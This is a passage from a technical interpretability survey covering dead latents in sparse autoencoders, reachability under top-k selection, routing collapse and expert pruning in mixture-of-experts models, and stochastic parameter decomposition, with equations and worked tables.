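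The estimator assigns every silent latent the same frequency, so it doesn't identify which ones are rare. If 632 latents with a frequency of zero joined the 368 in the example, the estimate would fall to about 0.37 in 10 million, which is too low for the 368 and too high for the 632. The estimate is also too low when activations cluster, because a latent that appears in only one document may fire there ten times and so not count towards $N_1$. Counting documents instead of tokens corrects for this, with $N_1$ as the number of latents active in exactly one document and $N$ as the number of documents.

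### Windows and thresholds in published work

Researchers call a component dead if it never activates over a chosen window of inputs, or if it activates less often than a chosen minimum frequency. Gao and colleagues took their window of 10 million tokens from Templeton and colleagues, who had trained an autoencoder with 34 million latents. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), also counts latents that fire extremely rarely as dead, and suggests 0.01% as a possible threshold, to be adapted to the case.

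The last column of the table gives the 95% bound for one component, assuming the inputs are independent. The final row is a threshold on the frequency itself, so it involves no bound.

| Work | Dead if | Frequency limit |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | silent for 10 million tokens | $3 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Zhuo and colleagues | silent for about 8.2 million training tokens | $3.7 \times 10^{-7}$ |
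| MacMillan and Ouellette | outside the top $k$ for 5 million vectors | $6 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| *SynthSAEBench* | silent for 1 million samples | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Du and colleagues | silent for 1 million tokens | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Barez and colleagues | active on fewer than 0.01% of inputs | $10^{-4}$ |

Bushnaq and colleagues apply their threshold of $10^{-6}$ to the mean causal importance, not to a count, so it does not belong in this table.

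Some of these windows move forward during training. The software records how long ago each latent last fired and flags the latent once the gap exceeds the window. Gao and colleagues used batches of 131,072 tokens in most experiments, so 10 million tokens pass in about 76 training steps. The encoder changes at every step, so a rolling count covers a series of slightly different autoencoders rather than the single one measured after training. A latent also loses its flag when it fires again. With a 10-million-token window, a latent that fires at a steady rate of 1 in 10 million tokens would be flagged about 37% of the time.

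A hypothetical dictionary of 10,000 latents shows how much the choice matters. Each entry is the average number of latents that would count as dead, assuming tokens are independent.

| Latents | True frequency | Silent for 1 million | Silent for 5 million | Silent for 10 million | Below 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | $10^{-2}$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2,000 | $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2,000 |
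| 1,000 | $10^{-6}$ | 368 | 7 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 500 | $10^{-7}$ | 452 | 303 | 184 | 500 |
| 500 | 0 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| **All 10,000** | | **1,320** | **810** | **684** | **4,000** |

The share of latents counted as dead ranges from 6.8% to 40%, although only 5% never fire. The shares from the three windows differ by less than a factor of two. The minimum frequency gives the highest share because it also removes 2,000 latents that fire about 30 times per million tokens.

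A fixed minimum frequency becomes stricter as dictionaries grow. The latents' frequencies add up to $L_0$, so at most $L_0/\tau$ latents can have a frequency of at least $\tau$. One of Gao and colleagues' autoencoders for GPT-2 Small had about 2 million latents and $k = 32$. At most $32/0.0001 = 320{,}000$ of them can fire on at least 0.01% of tokens, so at least 84% would count as dead under that threshold, whatever they had learned. If all 2 million latents fired equally often, each would fire about 160 times in 10 million tokens. Shares of dead latents can therefore be compared across dictionaries of very different sizes only with a threshold that shrinks with the average frequency $k/n$, or a window that grows with $n/k$.

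### Dead latents that still fire

In *SynthSAEBench*, the artificial samples are independent, so the $3/N$ bound needs no correction for dependence within documents. The frequency of every feature is also known in advance. The standard data set has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and the rarest are present in about 0.05% of samples, or 500 in a million. An accurate detector of even the rarest feature would almost certainly activate at least once in a million samples. If a latent never activates in that many samples, the reason cannot be that its feature was absent.

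The benchmark covered several kinds of autoencoder, each with 4,096 latents and trained on 200 million samples. L0 ranged from 15 to 45, with five random seeds per setting, and dead latents were counted over 1 million samples. Autoencoders that select latents across the batch had more dead latents at the lowest L0. The increase was larger in the Matryoshka variant, which is trained to reconstruct the input from its first 128, 512 and 2,048 latents separately, as well as from all 4,096. Both kinds were trained with AuxK, an extra loss meant to revive dead latents.

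These latents still fired occasionally, but far less often than once per window. If the window is the same million samples, they fired less than 1/500 as often as the rarest feature. Counting over a longer window would therefore reclassify some of them as alive, though they would be no more useful.

The authors suggest that training had settled into poor local minima, where no small adjustment brings an improvement. This is plausible because the data contained four times as many features as the autoencoder had latents, all common enough to learn, so a shortage of features cannot explain the unused latents. In a real network, such a shortage might explain them, and a handful of activations in a long count would not distinguish it from poor training.

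Matching pursuit autoencoders had no dead latents in any setting. They choose latents one at a time, taking whichever best matches what the earlier choices left unexplained. They also had the best reconstruction but recovered the true features poorly, so an autoencoder can use all of its latents and still learn the wrong ones. Ordinary ReLU autoencoders had no problem with dead latents either, as long as training increased the sparsity penalty gradually.

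### Dead on the data or unreachable by any vector

Counting activations cannot show whether a latent's trigger is missing from the data or nothing could trigger it. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines two regions in which a latent is active, one within the data and one within the space of all vectors. In those terms, a latent is dead on the data if the first region is empty, and unreachable if the second is empty too.

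One example has three latents, $k = 2$ and inputs that are single numbers. The scores on input $x$ are $1$, $x + 2$ and $2 - x$. At $x = 0$ they are 1, 2 and 2, so the rule leaves out the first latent. At $x = 2$ they are 1, 4 and 0, so the rule selects the first latent. If every input in the data lies strictly between $-1$ and $1$, the other two latents always score above 1, so the first latent is dead on the data but reachable.

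With ReLU, almost every latent is reachable, because a long enough vector along its encoder direction makes its score positive. The exception is a latent whose encoder weights are all zero and whose bias is zero or negative. The same argument applies to JumpReLU, with its threshold in place of zero.

Top-k also requires that fewer than $k$ other latents score higher. Suppose that all encoder directions $w_i$ have length one and that there are no encoder biases. Choose the input so that $x - b = w_i$, which means presenting latent $i$ with its own encoder direction. The scores are

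$$p_i = w_i \cdot w_i = 1, \qquad p_j = w_j \cdot w_i = \cos\theta_{ij},$$

where $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between the two directions. The cosine is below 1 unless the directions are identical, so latent $i$ ranks first and the rule selects it for every $k$. Each latent therefore wins on some vector. Exact copies are the one complication, since more than $k$ of them would tie and the tie-breaking rule might always leave out the same ones.

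**Biases.** Let $\beta_i$ be the encoder bias of latent $i$, and present it with $c\,w_i$ for some positive number $c$. Its score is $c + \beta_i$, and that of latent $j$ is $c\cos\theta_{ij} + \beta_j$. Latent $i$ ranks first with a positive score once $c$ is greater than $-\beta_i$ and

$$c > \frac{\beta_j - \beta_i}{1 - \cos\theta_{ij}} \quad\text{for every other } j.$$

Some $c$ always satisfies this, so biases alone cannot make a latent unreachable, but they can make the required $x - b$ very long. If latent $j$'s bias is 0.5 higher than latent $i$'s and the cosine between their directions is 0.9, $c$ must exceed 5. If the length of $x - b$ never exceeds 1, no input puts latent $i$ ahead of latent $j$, because the directions can give latent $i$ a lead of at most $\|w_i - w_j\| = \sqrt{2 - 2 \times 0.9} \approx 0.45$. Limits on length are common in practice. For example, Gao and colleagues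 rescale every input to length one before subtracting $b$ and encoding it.

Encoder weight vectors of unequal length can make a latent unreachable even without biases. Let three latents have encoder weights $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.4, 0.4)$, with $k = 1$. On the input $(x_1, x_2)$, the third scores $0.4(x_1 + x_2)$. When this is positive, the larger of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is at least half their sum, so one of the first two latents scores higher. When it is negative, the ReLU sets the third latent to zero even if it ranks first. In general, a latent can never be selected with $k = 1$ if its encoder weights lie inside the convex hull of the other latents' encoder weights and the origin. A larger $k$ makes it less likely that a latent is unreachable. With $k = 2$, the input $(1, 0)$ gives scores of 1, 0 and 0.4, so the rule selects the first and third latents.

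Enclosure is much harder in many dimensions than in two. *SynthSAEBench* calculates that among 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, a direction's largest cosine with any other averages about 0.15. Suppose one latent's encoder weights have length 0.2 and all the others have length 1. If the input is the short latent's own weights, that latent scores $0.2^2 = 0.04$, and the highest-scoring other latent typically scores about $0.2 \times 0.15 = 0.03$. This is only a rough guide because trained encoder directions aren't random, but it suggests that few latents are strictly unreachable unless their weights have shrunk a great deal. A researcher can test each dead latent by presenting its own direction to the encoder. If the rule selects the latent, it is reachable, but if not, some other vector might still get it selected.

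The more common obstacle is probably that the network never produces a vector on which the latent would win. For instance, if we add a third coordinate to the last example, the encoder weights could be $(1, 0, 0)$, $(0, 1, 0)$ and $(0.4, 0.4, 0.82)$. All three now have a length of about one, and the third latent wins when the input points in its own direction. But if the third coordinate of the data is always zero, the scores are the same as before, and with $k = 1$ the third latent never wins. When the data vary in only a few directions, only the part of each encoder vector that lies in those directions affects the ranking, and these parts differ in length even if the full vectors don't. Simon and colleagues found a few layers, mainly in protein and genomic models, where the variance lay in so few directions that most latents could not win the top-k competition, even after the mean activation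 was subtracted.

Whether a latent will ever fire in use depends on the set of vectors that the network can produce on some input. This set includes the sampled vectors but is only part of the space of all vectors. Nobody can search it completely, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{300}$ texts of 64 tokens. If a latent is silent on a large sample but some artificial vector activates it, there may or may not be a text that also activates it. The artificial vector also reveals little about what the latent represents. As Zhang and colleagues point out, training optimises reconstruction and sparsity on observed data and does not explicitly constrain where a latent's boundary runs elsewhere.

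## Experts that a router never picks

The latents discussed so far compete for selection individually. A mixture of experts adds an earlier stage, in which a router selects which experts run. If the router never selects an expert, none of that expert's latents activate, however well they would have matched the input.

### Three ways of choosing

Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, split one large autoencoder into $N$ small ones to save computation. An ordinary autoencoder scores every latent on every input, although it keeps only a few. The Switch autoencoder first gives each expert a probability,

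$$p(x) = \text{softmax}\big(W_r(x - b_r)\big),$$

where softmax turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Only the expert $i^*$ with the highest probability runs. Each expert $E_i$ is a small top-k autoencoder, and the reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = p_{i^*}(x)\,E_{i^*}(x - b) + b .$$

Training the router on the reconstruction error requires the factor $p_{i^*}(x)$, because picking the largest of several numbers has no useful gradient.

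An expert is inactive if the router never gives it the highest probability. A latent is inactive if its expert never runs, or if the latent is never among the top $k$ when the expert runs. Mudide and colleagues do not report how many experts or latents were inactive. They trained without AuxK or any other method for reducing dead latents, and left such methods to future work on larger models.

The Mixture of Decoders, which Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025) describe in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, replaces an MLP with tens of thousands of linear maps. A gate scores the experts and keeps the $K$ highest scores, $a = \text{TopK}(G^{\top}x)$, with a ReLU to prevent negative values. An encoder computes a vector $h$ in which any number of entries can be non-zero, and the output is

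$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} a_n W_n^{\top} h, \qquad W_n = D\,\text{diag}(c_n).$$

All experts share the matrix $D$, and expert $n$ rescales the columns of $D$ by the numbers in $c_n$. For Llama 3.2 3B, 86,015 experts with separate matrices would need 2.16 trillion parameters, while the shared form needs 604 million. An unused expert therefore wastes only its scaling vector $c_n$ and its column of the gate.

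Oldfield and colleagues counted how often the gate chose each expert over about a million tokens. They report "very few" dead experts and show a histogram, but don't give an exact count. With 21,490 experts on GPT-2 and $K = 32$ chosen per token, the average expert runs on 0.15% of tokens, or about 1,500 times in the sample, so an expert that never runs is a clear outlier. At the other extreme, one expert ended up running on every token, which left 31 places for the rest. When they varied $K$ at random during training, this shared expert largely disappeared, with little loss of accuracy.

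At Anthropic, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, also replace an MLP with linear maps, but without a common router. Each map has its own gate:

$$f(x) = \sum_t \phi(e_t \cdot x - b_t)\; U_t V_t x .$$

Here $\phi$ is an activation function, and $U_tV_t$ is a matrix of limited rank. The number of active transforms isn't fixed, so a transform isn't excluded because another scores higher. It can still stop activating, because the loss contains a penalty proportional to its activation times the size of its matrix.

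Lindsey and colleagues give no count of unused transforms, but they report that transforms of higher rank are active more often. For each transform of rank 512 there are 2 of rank 256, 4 of rank 128, 8 of rank 64 and 16 of rank 32, so each of the five sizes holds about a fifth of the parameters. The share of transforms that are dead therefore means little without their sizes. If all the rank-32 transforms were dead, 52% of the transforms would be dead, but only about 20% of the parameters would be wasted.

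### Frequencies at two levels

In a Switch autoencoder, a latent can fire only when its expert runs. Let $r_i$ be the share of tokens that the router sends to expert $i$, and $q_{ij}$ the share of those tokens on which latent $j$ of that expert fires. The latent's overall frequency is

$$f_{ij} = r_i\, q_{ij} \le r_i .$$

One of the autoencoders that Mudide and colleagues trained on GPT-2 Small had 64 experts with 384 latents each, or 24,576 latents in total. If the router uses all experts equally, each one runs on $1/64 = 1.56\%$ of tokens. With $k = 64$, a latent fires on average on $64/384 = 16.7\%$ of its expert's tokens and on 0.26% of all tokens. An ordinary top-k autoencoder with the same size and $k$ also averages 0.26%, so the overall frequencies don't show how often latents fire when their expert runs.

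Equal use also means that no latent can fire on more than 1.56% of tokens. This rules out latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens, which Sun and colleagues found in ordinary autoencoders. If the network has a signal that is present on every token, each expert needs its own latent for it.

Real routers don't divide tokens quite equally. The table shows five invented latents from different experts, counted over a million tokens.

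| Latent | Tokens sent to its expert | Tokens on which it fires | Overall frequency | Frequency when its expert runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200,000 | 2,000 | 0.2% | 1% |
| B | 15,625 | 2,000 | 0.2% | 12.8% |
| C | 500 | 5 | 0.0005% | 1% |
| D | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

Latent C looks nearly dead by its overall frequency, but it fires as often as A when their experts run. Latents D and E are both dead on this sample. D's expert ran on 500 tokens, so by the $3/N$ rule D could still fire on up to 0.6% of the tokens its expert receives, and its count of zero is hardly evidence that it is useless. E's expert never ran, so the other 383 latents in that expert are dead too. A histogram of overall frequencies would show 384 dead latents without showing that they all belong to one unused expert. A report therefore needs to give the share of tokens each expert receives,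 each latent's overall frequency, and its frequency when its expert runs.

When several experts run at once, one of them can contribute nothing. The Scale autoencoder in *Beyond Redundancy* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) runs two or more experts per input, then applies a single top-k to all their latents together. Suppose $k = 3$, one expert's highest scores are 2.1, 1.4 and 0.9, and the other's are 0.6 and 0.3. The top three scores all belong to the first expert, so none of the second expert's latents fire, but the router's count for the second expert still goes up.

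### Routing collapse

An expert can fall out of use because experts improve only on the inputs they receive. Oldfield and colleagues point out that each expert gets a training signal only from the tokens routed to it. In a Switch autoencoder this can feed on itself:

1. At the start, random weights give one expert slightly more tokens than the others.
2. Training improves that expert on those tokens. The experts that didn't run learn nothing from them.
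3. The output is multiplied by the expert's probability. If the expert alone would reproduce the vector well but its probability is 0.4, the reconstruction is too short, and training raises the probability.
4. The probabilities add up to 1, so those of the other experts fall on that token and on similar ones.
5. The favoured expert wins more tokens, and the cycle repeats from step 2.

When the router stops sending tokens to an expert, the expert stops learning from the reconstruction error, while the router can keep lowering the probability it assigns to that expert. This failure, called routing collapse, resembles a latent dropping out of the top $k$, except that the expert's hundreds of latents drop out together.

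The usual remedy is a load-balancing loss. Mudide and colleagues compute it over a batch as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = N\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i P_i ,$$

where $P_i$ is the average probability of expert $i$. They add it to the reconstruction error with a weight of $\alpha d$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $\alpha = 3$. With 64 experts, the loss is 1 if use and probabilities are both equal, and 64 if one expert takes every token with certainty. The shares $r_i$ are counts and have no gradient, so training acts on the probabilities. It lowers them most for the experts with the most tokens, which raises those of idle experts until they win some tokens and begin to learn.

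The loss can be lower when experts are used unequally than when they are used equally, although Mudide and colleagues describe it as lowest when use is equal. For example, a router might give two experts probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 on nine tokens, and 0 and 1 on a tenth. The first expert receives 90% of the tokens, but its average probability is only 0.459, so the loss is $2(0.9 \times 0.459 + 0.1 \times 0.541) = 0.93$, compared with 1 for equal use. Checking how evenly the experts are used therefore requires counting the tokens each one receives, even when the loss is low.

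A router doesn't always collapse onto a few experts. Oldfield and colleagues trained on reconstruction error alone and attribute their low number of dead experts to a low learning rate. Mudide and colleagues tried balancing weights $\alpha$ from 0.001 to 100, with 16 and 32 experts, and the reconstruction error did not depend strongly on $\alpha$. A collapse onto one of 16 experts would have left 1,536 usable latents out of 24,576, which should have raised the error noticeably. Such a collapse probably didn't happen even with the weakest balancing they tried, though only counts of how often each expert was picked could confirm this.

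### Balanced but redundant

A router can use all the experts equally even if they have learned the same things. For example, if an autoencoder had 64 identical experts and its router divided the tokens evenly among them regardless of content, each expert would run on 1.56% of tokens, the load-balancing loss would be close to its ideal value, and there might be no dead latents. But the autoencoder would have only 384 different latents instead of 24,576.

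In practice, the experts in a Switch autoencoder partly duplicate one another. Mudide and colleagues counted a latent as a near-duplicate if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with that of another latent. An ordinary top-k autoencoder had practically none. In Switch autoencoders of the same size, 5 to 10% of latents were near-duplicates, with fewer at larger $k$. They also compared each expert's latents in a 16-expert Switch autoencoder with their closest matches in every other expert. All pairs of experts were more alike than random blocks of latents from an ordinary autoencoder, and some pairs were very similar.

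Mudide and colleagues attribute the copies to routing. Only one expert runs per token, and concepts can't be divided into groups so that all those that occur together are in the same group. A concept that occurs alongside many others therefore needs a latent in several experts. If a concept is present on 1% of tokens and eight experts share those tokens equally, each copy fires on 0.125% of tokens. All eight copies are alive and each is needed when its expert runs, but they represent one concept. The dictionary therefore contains fewer distinct concepts than live latents, and each copy fires less often than the concept occurs.

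Duplication may also explain why Switch autoencoders reconstructed GPT-2's activations slightly worse than top-k autoencoders with the same number of latents. With the same amount of computation, Switch autoencoders did better because they could have up to eight times as many latents. But when Xu and colleagues tested a Switch autoencoder with 32 experts of 768 latents each, it failed to beat a top-k autoencoder with 768 latents in total. They attribute this to redundancy among the experts, but their experts were also far smaller than those in the first comparison, which had 24,576 latents each, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

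Xu and colleagues address this problem with the Scale autoencoder, which makes two changes. The first is to send each input to more than one expert. With one expert per input, they found high error and unstable training. Two experts did much better, and adding more helped little. The second change, feature scaling, splits an expert's encoder directions into their average and each latent's deviation from it, then multiplies the deviations by a learned factor. With the weights held fixed, this can't change the ranking of latents inside an expert, because the average adds the same amount to every score and the factor multiplies all differences equally. It can change how the $k$ places are divided between experts, and it alters how the weights develop in training. Xu and colleagues report 99% less redundancy than in earlier autoencoders with experts.

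### Experts in language models

The experts in a mixture-of-experts language model are parts of the network itself, not of a description fitted to it afterwards, so removing one changes the model. Engineers can save memory by removing experts. In Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the experts contain 116 billion of the 122 billion parameters, and all of them occupy memory even though each layer runs only 8 of its 256 experts per token. *Higher-Order Pruning of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, by Tseng, Kaul and colleagues (2026), compares several rules for choosing which experts to delete.

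Each rule starts from a calibration set, a sample of text on which the researchers record what the experts do. Let $n_k$ be the number of tokens on which expert $k$ runs. Its contribution $m_k(x)$ on a token $x$ is the length of its output vector multiplied by the weight that the router gives it, or zero if the expert doesn't run. The simplest rule deletes the experts with the smallest $n_k$, the least often chosen. REAP, which Tseng and colleagues regard as the best earlier method, ranks experts by their average contribution when they run:

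$$S_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{x} m_k(x) .$$

The expert's frequency cancels out, so it doesn't affect the ranking. An expert that runs on 0.5% of tokens and contributes 3 each time ranks above one that runs on 5% and contributes 0.2 each time, whereas the frequency rule would delete the first.

The third rule, HOPE, which is their own, also considers pairs. If two experts each contribute 1 to the same token in the same direction, deleting one causes a squared error of 1, but deleting both causes an error of 4, not 2. HOPE records

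$$F_{ij} = \frac{1}{n_{ij}}\sum_{x} m_i(x)\,m_j(x),$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of tokens on which both experts run, and looks for the set of deletions with the smallest sum of $F_{ij}$ over all its pairs, including each expert paired with itself. Tseng and colleagues prove that a version of this sum limits the error, up to a constant factor. In that version, however, the average runs over all tokens, so rarely used experts count for less. They switched to the average over shared tokens because it kept rare but strong pairs from being undervalued, and the proof doesn't cover the switch.

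The table gives the mean score on eight benchmarks for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which also has 256 experts per layer. The complete model scored 48.9. "Code" means calibration on programming exercises, and "agent" means calibration on transcripts of AI agents fixing software.

| Experts deleted | Frequency, code | REAP, code | HOPE, code | Frequency, agent | REAP, agent | HOPE, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
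| 10% | 48.4 | 48.5 | 48.5 | 46.6 | 48.4 | 49.0 |
| 20% | 47.5 | 48.2 | 48.8 | 33.0 | 48.1 | 48.1 |
| 30% | 34.1 | 48.5 | 48.1 | 28.0 | 48.1 | 46.4 |
| 40% | 36.1 | 43.2 | 46.9 | 22.5 | 45.7 | 45.6 |
| 50% | 32.2 | 43.0 | 42.9 | 20.0 | 42.6 | 43.9 |

Deleting the least-chosen tenth of experts did little harm, so a very low frequency is some evidence that an expert matters little. At higher deletion rates, the frequency rule fell far behind. Deleting 30% of the experts cost the model 15 to 21 points when they were selected by frequency, but less than a point when they were selected by REAP. Frequency ranked last of five rules in 43 of 54 combinations of model, calibration set, deletion rate and benchmark type. HOPE had the best average rank, though the table shows only a small, inconsistent lead over REAP on this model.

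Comparing two of the other rules shows the effect of frequency more directly. One ranks experts by the total size of their output over all the tokens on which they run, and the other by the average size, so the total is the average multiplied by the number of those tokens. With agent calibration and half the experts deleted, the model scored 26.8 under the total and 41.2 under the average, so multiplying by frequency made the ranking much worse. On the larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, with 40% deleted, the total did slightly better than the average after code calibration (42.3 against 41.6) but much worse after agent calibration (33.4 against 41.2).

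Choosing experts to delete by frequency gave the highest score in one test on the larger model. With 20% deleted after code calibration, the model scored 40.4, against 39.3 for the complete model and 38.8 for HOPE. The lead came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, where the score rose from 26.7 to 46.8. The complete model's score was close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which is implausibly low for a model of this size. The deletions may have changed how the model formats its answers more than they changed its knowledge.

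### Unused on which text?

The frequency columns of the table differ so much because the two calibration sets make different experts look unused. The difference is largest on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which the complete 35-billion-parameter model scored 92.2. Deleting the 20% of experts chosen least often on programming exercises left it with a score of 93.2. When agent transcripts were used to select the experts instead, deleting 20% reduced the score to 26.0, and deleting 30% reduced it to 10.9. MMLU scores differed little between the two calibration sets (60.0 and 62.2). The larger model showed the same pattern, scoring 11.6 on GSM8K when 30% of its experts were deleted after agent calibration. Experts that matter for arithmetic word problems presumably run so seldom in agent transcripts that they count as unused.

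The better rules also depend on the calibration set, but this does less damage. Tseng and colleagues compared the lists of deleted experts from the two sets by dividing the number of experts on both lists by the number on at least one. This gave about 0.6 for both REAP and HOPE, which means that about a quarter of the deleted experts differ if the lists are equally long. Repeating the calibration with a new sample from the same set gave more than 0.95, so the disagreement comes from the kind of text, and a larger sample of the same kind would not remove it. With REAP and half the experts deleted, the 35-billion-parameter model still scored 93.9 and 89.7 on GSM8K after the two calibrations.

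Salim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning*, found that the choice of calibration data mattered even less. In each layer of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, they kept the set of experts that best preserved the layer's output. They could delete about half the experts before performance fell below that of the complete model. Pruned models calibrated on mathematics problems, general web text or a private Chinese corpus all scored higher than the complete model on MathQA (0.389 to 0.408, against 0.365) and MMLU (0.585 to 0.617, against 0.563). English calibration text also worked for benchmarks in six other languages, as long as the deletions were moderate. The tests covered mathematics and general knowledge, so the deleted experts may have mattered for something else, such as programming.

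The router did choose these experts, but the model worked without them because other experts could take their place. Salim and colleagues suggest that load balancing makes experts more alike by sending tokens to experts that aren't the best match. They didn't test this by comparing models trained with and without balancing. If they are right, the loss that prevents unused experts also produces redundant ones, as one would expect from the duplicated latents in Switch autoencoders.

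Deleting experts can also bring others into use. When a deleted expert would have ranked in the top 8, the router picks the next-highest-ranked expert instead. An expert that never ran in the full model because it always ranked ninth may run constantly in the smaller one.

None of these rules can assess an expert that never runs on the calibration set. Its average output is zero divided by zero, and HOPE sets such entries of $F$ to zero, so the expert is among the first to be deleted. REAP and HOPE correct for how rarely an expert runs only if it runs at least once.

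## Weight components that the network never needs

Pruning showed that a language model can often do without experts that its router chose. Parameter decomposition uses that kind of test to define activity, so a subcomponent is active on an input if removing it, fully or partly, would change the network's output.

Suppose a ReLU neuron receives $+3$ from subcomponent C, $-4$ from subcomponent D and $-1$ from everything else on some token. The total is $-2$, so the output is zero. Removing some or all of C leaves the total between $-5$ and $-2$, so the output stays at zero and the network doesn't need C, even though C responds strongly. Removing D would raise the total to $+2$ and switch the neuron on, so the network needs D. Bushnaq and colleagues expect many cases like C because of interference between overlapping directions.

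Researchers cannot find out which subcomponents a network needs by testing every combination of removals. Twenty subcomponents allow about a million combinations, each requiring a separate run of the network, and partial removals make the number infinite. Researchers have tried three ways to avoid testing them all.

### Ranking by gradient attribution

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition. They treat all the weights of a network as one long vector and write it as a sum of components, each as long as the whole vector. Training repeats four steps:

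1. Run the network on an input and compute the gradient of the output with respect to the weights.
2. Use the gradient to estimate how much each component contributes to the output. This estimate is the component's attribution.
3. Add up the $k$ components with the highest attributions and run the network again with only those weights.
4. Adjust the components so that the second run gives the same output as the first.

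Other losses make the components add up to the original weights and keep each component simple. In practice, Braun and colleagues choose the top components across a batch, so the number chosen can vary between inputs.

A weight component can die much as a latent does under top-k selection, by never ranking high enough to be selected. Braun and colleagues tested the method on a small network that computes 100 functions with only 50 neurons. Components often died in training, so they started with 130 to end up with 100. When they spread the neurons over two layers, they started with 200. They also removed half of the components at random, sparing those responsible for the current input. The output usually changed little, but some components also computed part of a second function, and removing them made the output worse when that function was in use.

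The method needs a value for $k$ in advance, and a wrong value distorts the components. When $k$ was larger than the number of functions in use, the method had to activate extra components, and training spread a single function over several of them. A value that is too small can hide shared structure. The attribution-based method split the small network's output matrix into about 100 pieces, one for each function. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, found instead that the matrix acts as one block, which the network needs whichever function is in use. They attribute the earlier result to a poor choice of $k$. This fits the way top-k works, because if $k$ allows only about one active component per function in use, none is left for a block that all functions share, and each function's component has to include its own piece of that block.

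Gradient attributions can also miss a component that the network needs. In the neuron example, a small change to the weights leaves the total below zero, so the gradient through the neuron is zero and both C and D get an attribution of zero, even though the network needs D but not C.

### Learned importance and random masks

The stochastic method drops both $k$ and the gradient estimate. It splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents and trains a second, small network to predict the causal importance $g_c(x)$ of each subcomponent $c$ on each input $x$. The importance sets a lower limit on how far training may shrink the subcomponent:

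$$m_c = g_c(x) + \big(1 - g_c(x)\big)\,r_c, \qquad W'(x) = \sum_c m_c\, U_c V_c^{\top}, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1 .$$

The mask $m_c$ multiplies the subcomponent, and $W'$ replaces the original matrix. An importance of 1 fixes the mask at 1, which leaves the subcomponent unchanged, while an importance of 0 allows any mask from 0 to 1. An importance of 0.25 allows masks from 0.25 to 1, so $r_c = 0.4$ gives a mask of $0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.4 = 0.55$.

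Ideally, the masked network gives the original output for every possible choice of the numbers $r_c$. At each training step the method draws them at random and penalises any difference in the output. That loss alone would be lowest if every importance were 1, since nothing would then change. A second loss therefore charges for importance:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{importance}} = \sum_c |g_c(x)|^p .$$

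The penalty lowers every importance until further removal would damage the output. In their 2026 work on a language model, Bushnaq and colleagues reduce the penalty's exponent $p$ from 2 to 0.4 during training. An importance of 1 always adds 1 to the penalty, but an importance of 0.1 adds 0.01 at the start and about 0.40 at the end. This increase pushes small importances to zero late in training.

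The researcher still has to choose the weight of this penalty. In the network with 100 functions, several subcomponents became important for the same function when the penalty was too weak, while too strong a penalty pushed importances far below 1 and spoiled the reconstruction. The 2025 paper on the stochastic method nevertheless reports that this weight needs much less precise tuning than $k$.

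Subcomponents can also keep learning while the network doesn't need them. Random masks leave even a subcomponent with zero importance partly present almost all the time, so gradients from the output error can still update it, whereas a component outside the top $k$ in a top-k method receives no gradient from the reconstruction.

A toy network that compresses five inputs into two dimensions has a known correct decomposition, with one subcomponent for each column of its weight matrix. Each column corresponds to one input. Of 20 subcomponents, five matched the columns and the 15 spare ones shrank to a negligible size.

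### Masks chosen to do harm

The masking formula shows why two subcomponents that cancel each other must both count as needed. Suppose A adds 4 to an output and B subtracts 4. The masked network outputs

$$4m_A - 4m_B,$$

which has to stay at zero for every permitted pair of masks. If both importances are 0, the masks $m_A = 1$ and $m_B = 0$ give an output of 4. If only A has an importance of 1, then $m_B = 0$ still gives 4. The output is guaranteed to stay at zero only if both importances are 1.

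Random masks only partly enforce this. With both importances at 0, the average error is $4/3$, a third of the worst case. The gap between average and worst case widens with many subcomponents, because random errors tend to cancel out while a few combinations cause large errors. Bushnaq and colleagues found such combinations in decompositions trained on random masks alone.

The adversarial method that produced the language-model decomposition searches for masks that increase the error in the output. At each training step, one optimiser adjusts the numbers $r_c$ three times to increase this error, and another adjusts the subcomponents and importances to reduce it. The importances limit how far the search can change each mask, and it cannot mask a subcomponent with an importance of 1 at all. Training also uses random masks so that it doesn't focus on the worst cases at the expense of typical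 ones.

An additional penalty discourages subcomponents that combine several mechanisms. A subcomponent that is important on half of all tokens adds slightly more to the loss than two that are each important on a quarter add together. Without this penalty, merging two unrelated mechanisms into one subcomponent would not increase the loss.

### The count in a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the language model's 24 attention and MLP matrices but not its embeddings, and gave each layer the same number of subcomponents. The table shows how many were alive at the end of training (mean causal importance above $10^{-6}$) and how many had an importance above zero on an average token.

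| Layer | Subcomponents | Alive | Dead | Important per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,728 | 3,709 | 62% | 44.6 |
| 1 | 9,728 | 848 | 91% | 18.9 |
| 2 | 9,728 | 1,943 | 80% | 49.5 |
| 3 | 9,728 | 3,472 | 64% | 92.0 |
| **All** | **38,912** | **9,972** | **74%** | **205.0** |

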